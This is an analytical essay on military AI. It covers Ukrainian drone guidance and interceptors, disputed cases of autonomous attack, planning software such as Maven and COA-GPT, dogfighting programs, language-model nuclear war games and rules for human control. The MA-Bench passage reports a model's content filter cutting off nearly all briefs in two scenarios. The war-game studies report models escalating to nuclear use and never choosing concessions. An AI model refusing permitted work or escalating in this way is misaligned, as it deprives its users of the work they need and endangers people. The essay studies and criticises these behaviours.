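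The most widely quoted figures, from a CSIS study, put the success rate of drone strikes at about 10 to 20 per cent without onboard guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a crew needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit, which is five to ten at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. This roughly matches the study's statement that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine.

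CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold. That is correct for a rise from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, but a rise from 10 per cent would be at least sevenfold. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Their experience is valuable, but both groups had an interest in the guidance, as its buyers and sellers.

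The gain from onboard guidance also depends on which flights people count. Suppose 100 drones take off and half of them break down, lose their link or find no target before the pilot can mark one. Of the other 50, pilots steering by hand would hit with 15 and onboard guidance would hit with 38. Counting every drone that took off, guidance raises the hit rate from 15 to 38 per cent, about two and a half times. The gain looks fivefold if the guided rate counts only drones that had a marked target, which makes it 76 per cent, while the manual rate still counts every launch.

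Most other figures for drones without onboard guidance are higher than 10 to 20 per cent. RUSI's February 2025 study estimated that 20 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones reached their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025, reported in an essay for *War on the Rocks* that his team scored hits on 43 per cent of its flights, or 20 to 30 per cent if he included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) quotes his complaint in that essay that standard FPV drones are "highly susceptible" to jamming.

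| Who supplied the figure | Without onboard guidance | With onboard guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and manufacturers interviewed by CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Front-line pilots interviewed by CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | – |
| RUSI | 20–40% reach the target | – |
| Jajcay, for his own team | 43% of flights, or 20–30% including missions turned down | – |

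Pilots differ enough in skill to affect the comparison. If the army gave guidance kits to its best teams first, those teams might have hit 40 per cent of their targets without them, and the kits would have at most doubled their hit rate. If novices received the kits, the gain would be much greater. A fair test would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to the same crews in the same week, as Morse and Kimball recommended for anti-jamming devices in 1946.

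In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, announced the results of a trial in which seven companies' AI-guided drones took the same test. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls, according to the Censor.NET report *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

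A system that hits with probability *p* passes this test with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At 75 per cent it would pass about 84 per cent of the time, so six passes out of seven is what we would expect if the figure CSIS reported were right. But a system that hits only half the time would also pass half the time, so a pass is weak evidence about any single product. The published scenario mentions no jamming, decoys or bad weather, and it had no unguided drones for comparison.

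The ministry also claimed that the number of hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of 2026. It gave no starting figure, and the increase could reflect more guided drones as well as better ones.

### Interceptor drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone that it now builds itself as the Geran. Early Shaheds flew to fixed coordinates, much as the V-1 held a preset course, and Ukrainian teams with machine guns on trucks shot many of them down. The Germans could barely alter the V-1 during the summer of 1944, but Russia had modified the Shahed six times by mid-2025, according to a count by *The Economist* cited in Euromaidan Press' *How to annihilate 500 drones in one night when gunpowder runs low*. That is about one modification every five or six months since the first attacks. Shaheds began flying too high for machine guns,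 and in June 2025 a version appeared with a camera, image-recognition software and a radio link to an operator.

Ukraine's missiles could reach the higher drones, but Ukraine could not use them to shoot down hundreds of drones a night. According to TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*, a Patriot interceptor costs more than $5 million, while some interceptor drones cost about $1,000 and fly at nearly 200 miles an hour. Even if 100 of these drones missed for every hit, together they would cost about a fiftieth as much as one Patriot interceptor.

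Interceptors can also stop drones with onboard guidance. In 2026 Russia fitted some of its cheap Molniya attack drones with AI guidance, and jamming the link no longer stopped them. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that two interceptor models from the Ukrainian maker General Cherry brought down several of the AI-guided drones and accounted for 43 per cent of all the Molniyas Ukraine shot down that March.

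Totals for drones stopped by interceptors vary widely. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions*, from June 2026, cites a Reuters figure of about 1,500 Russian drones shot down. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that interceptors stopped 33,000 drones in March 2026 alone. The two figures can't be compared to measure progress, because the ministry counted drones of every type, presumably including small ones near the front, and the Reuters figure may be older.

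Makers have begun to automate interceptors too. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), SkyFall's P1-SUN Long can detect a target up to 800 metres away, then follow and destroy it once the operator confirms the target. DroneXL (2026) reports that SkyFall trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. The company claimed dozens of AI-assisted hits since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions. By those figures, people were still flying almost all of the successful attacks.

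Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced in June 2026 that another interceptor had automated 95 per cent of the process from launch to impact. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* adds that the operator still selects the target. The 95 per cent figure refers to the share of the work done by the machine, not its hit rate.

Shooting down Shaheds is better suited to automation than attacking vehicles. A drone stands out against the sky, and Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022, so a large drone approaching from Russia is very probably hostile. Hill made the proximity fuze usable in a similar way in 1944, by clearing his own aircraft from the sky over the coast. Near a working airport, the same interceptor would need a much better way to tell a drone from a light aircraft.

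Russia has already responded with jet-powered Gerans. An interceptor flying at 200 miles an hour can catch a propeller-driven Shahed flying at about 115 from two miles behind in less than a minute and a half. If the target flies at 300, the interceptor cannot catch it from behind, so its crew must launch it from ahead of the target. Earlier warning would help them do this, but better guidance on the interceptor would not. An industry official told Janes in June 2026 that at least two Ukrainian companies were testing jet-powered interceptors, and that one had shot down a Geran that was not jet-powered.

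### How Ukraine shortened the cycle

Ukrainian drone makers deal directly with the units that use their drones, so they hear quickly when something stops working. They can often change one part without redesigning the rest. CSIS describes guidance modules that fit many kinds of drone, though one company needed several weeks to a month to adapt its kit to each new model. Many makers train small image-recognition programs on small sets of pictures. These programs run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain, but each update is fitted closely to current conditions and may need replacing sooner when they change.

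To keep up, the government now buys guidance modules separately from the drones that carry them, and lets companies train their software on military data in a protected environment. Units earn points for hits they prove with video and spend them on equipment they choose from an online marketplace called Brave1 Market, so money goes to what works at the front. The system also rewards attacks that make good video, and a commander might value one attack on a supply route more than several easier attacks on targets that earn more points.

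The number of products has grown quickly. In May 2026 the defence ministry cleared 175 new systems for service, about 60 of them drones, according to TECH WARS's newsletter *Off the Trigger* (2026). The ministry counts more than 200 companies making AI drones and over 70 AI systems in use against enemy targets, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian news report on the September trial, *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

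Published figures for how long a single change takes range from weeks to years. Interviewees told CSIS that either side can copy the other's hardware in weeks, but that copying encrypted software takes much longer. Defence Blog reports that the interceptor Fedorov announced went from prototype to combat in under a year. Skydio took about two years to replace the drone that Russian jammers had defeated. These figures cover different kinds of change, and nobody has published a regular record of how often drone software is updated.

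The guidance modules had been in combat for at least two years before the September 2026 trial, which the ministry called the first large test of them with one scenario and clear criteria. A country under attack can be right to use a weapon that later turns out to be mediocre, because people also die while it waits. But combat mainly tests whether the weapon hits enemy targets, and it is a poor test for rare errors such as attacking an ambulance or a friendly vehicle. The flights in which the drone is most independent are also the hardest to check afterwards, because a drone that has lost its link sends back no picture of its final approach. Unless another drone is watching, the crew may never learn what it hit.

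The shorter cycle has not always delivered what its supporters predicted. About 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-guided. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense (2025) that she thought the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The article predicted at least a twelvefold increase in killing power. But if half of a fixed number of drones hit three and a half times as often as before, total hits rise only 2.25-fold.

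Ukraine probably missed the goal. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cites a finding by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale in mid-2025. The ministry's own claim for 2026 also suggests this. If AI-guided hits rose tenfold while total hits stayed about the same, AI-guided hits were at most a tenth of the total at the start of the year.

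### American purchases in quantity

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, boats and other systems within two years, mainly to deter China. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the programme fell short of expectations. By most accounts, the forces had received hundreds of systems by the deadline instead of thousands. In late 2025 the Pentagon started a separate billion-dollar programme to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones over about two years, with makers chosen through trials in which soldiers fly the drones.

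Comparing these numbers with Ukraine's millions of drones is a little unfair. Many of Replicator's weapons had to cover long distances over the Pacific, and one, the Switchblade 600, costs far more than an FPV drone that flies a few miles. Most of Ukraine's drones are also remotely piloted, so they would not count towards a goal for autonomous drones.

The Pentagon would find it harder to copy Ukraine's battlefield feedback than its drone production. Ukrainian units discover within days that a new jammer has defeated their drones, because the enemy has reason to use it. In peacetime nobody jams American drones every day with equipment designed for the purpose, and China has good reason to hide its best jammers until a war. A country that buys 100,000 drones in advance may find that all of them were built on the same wrong assumption. The US military nearly made this mistake with Skydio's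 X2, which used fixed frequencies. Exercises and competitions like those planned for Project Agincourt will help if the people playing the enemy are free to try whatever they like. Buying drones whose radios and software the forces can replace would also help, as would keeping some of the money for changes.

### Attacks in which nobody chose the target

For decades, landmines and the Harpy have attacked targets that no person selected. It is much less clear whether any weapon has done so in combat by recognising a vehicle or person through a camera.

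The best-known claim comes from Libya. In March 2020, Turkish-backed forces of the UN-recognised government drove the rebel commander Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. A year later, a panel of experts told the UN Security Council that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that dives on its target. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and weapon.

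The panel's wording does not establish that autonomous robots hunted people, though many newspapers reported this as the first time they had. The word "or" leaves unclear which weapons carried out which attacks, and a weapon that can work without a link to its operator may still have had one that day. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in a collection by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the panel's paragraphs beside an article from The Verge, which quotes the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the original paragraph, those words follow a mention of Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft missile systems and seem to refer to them.

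*The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute, likewise finds that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*). But STM had advertised the drone's onboard machine learning as a way to attack vehicles and people, so its denial does not settle the matter either.

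The Verge also interviewed two specialists. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied an autonomous attack. Jack McDonald accepted that the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously but saw no proof that it had, and pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles had hit the same troops. Kallenborn added that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same to an observer whether it is under its own control or a pilot's. The drone's software records or its operators' testimony might settle the question, but neither is public.

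Evidence from Ukraine is more recent but comes largely from the two sides in the war. The strongest candidate for a drone that picks its own targets is the Russian V2U, which Ukraine says can do so. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one in October 2025. Engineers can learn from a wreck whether a drone has a camera, a computer that can recognise vehicles, and a control link, but it is harder to tell whether a person marked the target in a particular attack.

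Ukraine's best-documented case was only partly autonomous. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hidden in trucks attacked bombers at Russian air bases. According to Business Insider, Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost their signal. People had planned the raid for over a year and chosen the bases, so even a drone that selected its own bomber was choosing among targets they intended to destroy.

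People who work on Ukrainian drones mostly say that fully independent weapons have not arrived. In March 2025, CSIS found that people still made the decision to attack. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that drones can follow a target, help with navigation and guide themselves at the end of a flight, but are not yet fully independent killer robots.

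Choosing a target is not the main remaining obstacle for autonomous drones. On a Swedish test range in January 2026, a drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it without further instructions. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people had set the mission's limits and a pilot was standing by with a working link. The range had no civilians, and nobody was trying to deceive the drone.

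*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026), an NPR report from late October, includes a warning from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year. Ukraine's defence ministry maintains that a human decides on the use of AI weapons. That could mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person decides to launch a drone that will find its own target. Jamming can turn the first kind of drone into the second if the designer has allowed it to keep searching after it loses the link to its operator.

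## Software that plans and chooses tactics, 2017 to 2026

Even when a drone guides itself over the last few hundred metres, people have planned its attack. They have decided which road to watch, how many drones to send and which vehicles are worth attacking. Since 2017 armed forces have also been automating parts of that planning. Designers of planning software write or train the rules that determine behaviour, rather than guessing how gunners and pilots will behave, as designers of anti-aircraft predictors had to.

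Target-finding software searches images and other data and marks possible targets, but people make the plan. Course-of-action software proposes plans, such as which aircraft should attack which target and by what route, and people choose between them. An agent is software that receives a goal, breaks it into tasks and assigns them to other machines, so a person might do no more than state the goal and watch. One product can do all three.

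In *Technology and Command*, the American officer McClure (2000) expected this change. He described how commanders had moved from giving orders in person to writing detailed plans, and then to setting a goal and letting subordinates work out how to reach it. He predicted that faster wars and smaller forces would push commanders back towards direct control, with more information than a person could handle, and that machines would then make and carry out some of the decisions. He was optimistic in thinking the first "machine commander" was nearly feasible, since most planning software publicly described in 2026 still advises a human commander.

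### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Its first task was to write software that detected and classified objects in the video. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that puts drone video, satellite images and other reports on one map. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion, and NATO bought a version the same spring.

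On 4 March 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was central to the American campaign in Iran. Citing that report, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that Claude works inside the Maven Smart System, where it helps to analyse intelligence and rank potential targets. Ranking targets goes further than detecting them because it depends on the campaign's aims. Park, Shim and Kim do not say that software approved any attack, and the Pentagon is not known to have published how often the rankings were wrong or officers overruled them.

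### From an order to a plan

Course-of-action software has to combine the commander's goal with the terrain, the available forces and the enemy. A program called COA-GPT does this with a language model whose instructions include military doctrine. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), a commander enters the mission as text or images and gets plans within seconds. A user can change the doctrine without retraining the model, so the program is less tied to one way of fighting.

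Park and colleagues, from South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and a university, have published a fuller design but have not tested it. It follows US Army planning doctrine and begins with the order from headquarters. A language model extracts the tasks stated in the order, the purpose of the operation and any constraints, such as a river across the route. The model also has to infer tasks the order leaves out. To take a hill, for example, a unit may first have to secure the road to it.

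Other software maps the battlefield in layers, such as high ground, rivers, roads and weather, and estimates where enemy units are. It starts with a template of enemy doctrine, which might place command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. The software fits this template to the terrain, adds the units that sensors have found and estimates the positions of the rest. The map shows observed units with solid lines and inferred ones with dashed lines.

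In a simplified example, a battalion has to take a hill and a road. The enemy has two companies and a platoon in front and part of a company behind. Ridges across the battalion's path help the defender, while the road helps the attacker move forward. The software generates plans from the available routes and forces, and simulates a battle between each plan and the enemy's most likely one. It compares the plans' chances of success, expected losses and reliability, and shows where each gained or lost an advantage. It then recommends one to the commander, who makes the decision.

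The commander makes the final choice, but the options and scores depend on assumptions made much earlier. The main one is that the enemy will follow its doctrine, which resembles the assumption built into predictors that an aircraft would fly straight. An enemy who knows this can depart from its doctrine, for example by putting a command post in a valley.

Testing each plan against only the most likely enemy plan is also risky, as these invented figures show:

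| Plan | Success if the enemy holds its forward line (60% likely) | Success if it falls back and counter-attacks (40% likely) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance along the road | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Advance over the ridges | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Software that simulates only the forward defence will recommend the road, although the ridges are the better choice overall. An enemy that expects the software to choose the road has a good reason to fall back.

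A simulated enemy that adapted could expose this weakness if it behaved like the real one. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on a NATO war game about the Arctic in which AI played the adversary. It concludes that such systems need to account better for leaders, institutions and strategic culture to behave realistically.

### Fast plans and missing judgements

The US Air Force has compared course-of-action software with human teams in a series of experiments called DASH:

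| Experiment | Human teams | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, reported in January 2026 | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable and tactically valid | Under a minute, with 97% of plans viable and tactically valid for the best program |

Breaking Defense calculates that the software in DASH-2 produced plans 400 times as fast as people did. Accounts of the plans' quality differ. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes the general who presented the results as saying that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that in one case a change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations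 from 70 to over 90 per cent. One fault had therefore invalidated at least a fifth of that program's recommendations. Different teams of human planners are less likely to make the same mistake.

The DASH-3 figures, from the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, compare the best program with typical human performance. This favours the software, and a comparison with the best human team would be fairer. The Air Force counted plans that were viable and tactically valid, but such a plan can still lose to an enemy who reacts well.

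Scale AI, which sells AI services to the American military, built *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) to test language models on mission analysis. In this step, which comes before planning, a staff reads all the documents and works out what the problem is. *MA-Bench* gave 20 models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. Experts had listed 1,257 things that a good brief should contain or avoid, and another model graded the briefs. Its grades matched those of a panel of four human planners at least as well as the planners' grades matched one another, though the planners' agreement was only moderate.

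The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that drew on several documents, and 33 per cent of those that the model had to infer. One scenario, for example, combined an operation to protect Cuban civilians with planning for regime change, which national leaders had yet to approve. A good brief had to say that the two must stay separate, because mixing them would support the accusation that the protection was a pretext for invasion.

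About six in ten of the missing points were plain omissions. The models did worst at listing what the commander still needed to find out (31 per cent) and fairly badly at identifying the decisions ahead (38 per cent). Omissions are hard for a commander to catch because every sentence in a fluent brief may be correct. The benchmark includes no briefs by human staff, so it does not show whether officers would have done better.

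It also found that the content filter of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off every brief in one scenario and four out of five in another. A staff relying on this model would have had almost no analysis of either crisis, because of a limit that neither the staff nor the enemy had set.

### Learning to dogfight

Software can also learn tactics by practising them. In 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper about one finalist, explains that DARPA began with dogfights because human pilots must master basic manoeuvres before harder missions. The eight finalists ranged from hand-written rules to systems that learned everything from practice. They trained against each other, human pilots and simple opponents supplied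 by DARPA, some of which flew like cruise missiles. In the final that August, a program by the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

Many entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. The paper's own entry used several policies, each trained for a different part of a fight, and learned when to switch between them.

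The reward strongly affects the tactics that a program learns. Suppose that shooting down the opponent earns 1 point and being shot down costs *c* points. A head-on attack wins 60 per cent of the time and loses 30 per cent, while a patient approach from behind wins 30 per cent and loses 10 per cent. Their average scores are

head-on: 0.6 − 0.3*c*, and from behind: 0.3 − 0.1*c*.

The program will therefore learn to attack head-on if *c* is below 1.5. An air force that values its own aircraft and pilot at three times the opponent's would want the program to avoid head-on attacks. Wiener warned of the same problem, on a larger scale, in war games.

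Heron's program won with close head-on gun attacks, which American pilots avoid in training because of the danger of collision. Its simulated sensors gave it the opponent's exact position at every moment, an advantage over the human pilot, who had to look around through a virtual-reality headset. If two jets close at 500 metres a second and a gun is useful between 900 and 150 metres, the shot lasts a second and a half. A half-second delay in tracking would use up a third of that time, so a tactic that works with perfect sensors may work poorly with real radar.

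### What changed in real aircraft

The next stage used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that a computer could fly it. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The programs had to follow the safety rules that human pilots follow in training, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. DARPA reported that its teams had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during 21 test flights. DARPA and the Air Force did not announce who won the dogfights.

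These flights tested whether a learned program could control a real fighter safely, but not whether it could find an opponent who was trying to hide. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that VISTA does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. It describes follow-on programmes meant to fill some of these gaps, including AIR, which studies groups of aircraft operating with incomplete information, and VENOM, which is to use F-16s with normal operational equipment.

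Software can enforce a safety limit separately from the program that chooses tactics. A control barrier function measures how far an aircraft is from a limit and restricts how quickly it may approach. If *h* is the height above a minimum altitude, the rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

With *α* = 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet a second when it is 2,000 feet above the minimum, but only 50 feet a second at 500 feet above it. If a command would break this rule, the software changes the command just enough to comply. A real aircraft cannot change its descent rate instantly, so its software has to calculate further ahead than this formula requires.

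In September 2024 the X-62A flew with a system of this kind. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the system passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. The pilot was human, so the flights do not show how a learned dogfighting program would behave with the limits in place. Such limits also affect tactics. A minimum altitude makes sense over a test range, but in war an opponent who knew about it could escape by diving below it.

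Dogfights are also a small part of modern air combat. *BVR Gym* (2024) describes missile combat beyond visual range as the most effective kind, and offers a simulator for it that uses the same flight model as AlphaDogfight. At that distance, success depends much more than in a dogfight on who detects whom and when each side fires or turns away. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the AI company Helsing tested a program that manoeuvred a Gripen E fighter for long-range shots and told the pilot when to fire. In one flight the opponent was a real Gripen, but the companies ran the tests themselves.

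### Language models in war games

Researchers have also put language models in charge of whole simulated countries. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side announced an intention and then took an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The game sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about the accident.

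*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead. It had 151 scenarios, put different real countries in the deciding role, and asked each model every question five times.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Eight American and Chinese models |
| Amount of play | 21 games, 329 turns | 9,514 prompts, about 380,000 answers |
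| Nuclear threats | At least one side made nuclear signals in every game | 8 to 22% of answers in escalation scenarios, depending on the model |
| Nuclear use | Models reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 to 86% of their games | Under 2% of answers in escalation scenarios |

Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Payne's figures are still much higher. They may overstate use, because they include every move above the tactical level on his scale, and some of those are threats. But his models were also playing to win against an opponent who kept escalating, while Jensen and colleagues' models answered one question at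 a time.

The models in Payne's games never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This suggests that a model that seems cautious in one test may not be in another. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of these the accident rule had made GPT-5.2's chosen action more extreme.

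The game's design may have encouraged escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and at first the AI players avoided war. This surprised League and Dawson, who then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They concluded that nobody knows where the escalation comes from.

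A model's behaviour in a game may also be a poor guide to its effect in a real headquarters. Jensen and colleagues say that their questions do not closely resemble real use, where a model would have documents, tools and special instructions, and could ask for more information or suggest private talks. They also had no human answers for comparison. Military versions of a model may behave differently from public ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested three public models in a simulated crisis, accepts this but argues that some risks would probably remain after retraining, because biases are hard to remove from a model.

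This objection is a strong reason not to use either study to estimate how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, but it is weaker against the finding that the answers are unstable. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model answered each prompt five times, with only the order of the options changed. It gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of prompts, and on 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Better documents might make the answers steadier, but a headquarters would need to test that before relying on one answer.

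### Agents and the commander's judgement

An agent can recommend a plan and also carry it out by directing other machines. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

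Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that the qualities that make AI agents useful also take judgement away from commanders. In her example, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. The agent decides which cameras to check, detects a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer. It could also send another sensor to look more closely and decide when it had enough evidence. A commander who approves the result made none of these choices and may not know about them.

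Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justify using agents based on language models to combine data and manage battles when lives are at stake, at least for the foreseeable future. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies already use them this way. Her main example of the work such agents might do is Anduril's Lattice, which connects sensors and weapons and can recommend actions, but she finds no public evidence that Lattice uses such an agent.

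Commanders have never seen all the evidence, since staff officers, like AI agents, decide what to pass on. But a commander knows his officers, can question them and can learn whose reports to doubt. An agent might keep a fuller record of its steps than a staff does, though the record is useful only if somebody has time to read it.

The opposing claim is that faster analysis gives commanders more time to judge. If an enemy attack is 20 minutes away and a staff needs 16 minutes to prepare plans, the commander has four minutes to choose. With software that takes eight seconds, he has almost 20. But this works only if he spends the saved time thinking, rather than attacking sooner or taking on more targets. In DASH-2, two companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem and one every 0.6 seconds. Nobody can judge plans at that rate,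 so the software has to rank them, and much of the judgement then lies in how it does so.

Evidence that automation frees people to judge better is thin. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an officer and an AI system weighing the military benefit of a cyberattack against the harm to civilians. For the first half-hour, their shared understanding improved and the officer's workload stayed manageable. Then, under high uncertainty, trust collapsed and the system lost most of its authority. The simulation used assumed numbers rather than measurements of real officers. Its workload equation, as printed, makes the officer's load grow faster when the machine takes over more work, the opposite of the effect the paper describes.

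Both claims could be true of the same system, because a commander may have more time but less of the evidence. To separate the two effects, researchers could give officers an agent's recommendation, hide contrary evidence in the data the agent had set aside, and vary both the officers' time and their access to the raw data. If officers with more time found the evidence only when they could see the raw data, saving time alone would not restore their judgement.

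## Rules for human control, 2012 to 2026

A rule for autonomous weapons can restrict the weapon, the way people use it, or both. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, contains examples of each. One of its protocols bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Another permits incendiary weapons but forbids dropping them from aircraft on a military target among a concentration of civilians. The protocol on mines restricts both use and design, by forbidding armies to direct mines at civilians and requiring nearly all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or guns scatter to destroy themselves within 30 days.

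CCW members have argued for more than a decade about whether autonomous weapons need a protocol too. If a rule covers only the weapon, an army can change how it uses the weapon without breaking the rule. Regulating only the use relies on commanders to know what the weapon will do.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. American diplomats explained in Geneva in 2018 that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and settings.

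Under the 2023 version of the directive, testing must show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work. Patriot crews in 2003 had little training in what their system's automatic functions could and could not do. The directive requires the forces to teach this to operators and commanders through training, doctrine and procedures.

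Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before development and again before they enter service. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval in an urgent case. An approved weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Under the directive, a new way of fighting can therefore require fresh approval for a weapon that nobody has altered.

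This approach is sensible, but testers can try only the countermeasures they think of, and officials have to decide what counts as a substantial change. The directive is also department policy rather than law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it. In November 2026 Lundgren and Wood were still using the 2023 text as the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

### What a legal review examines

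Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, already requires many states to check new weapons. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

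The reviewers, usually military lawyers advised by engineers and doctors, ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its expected use. A rifle passes although a soldier could shoot a civilian with it, because the soldier decides where to point it. An autonomous weapon does some of the aiming itself, so the reviewers also need to know how often it mistakes one object for another, and in what surroundings. If engineers measured its errors in a desert, approval is weak evidence that it can be used lawfully in a city.

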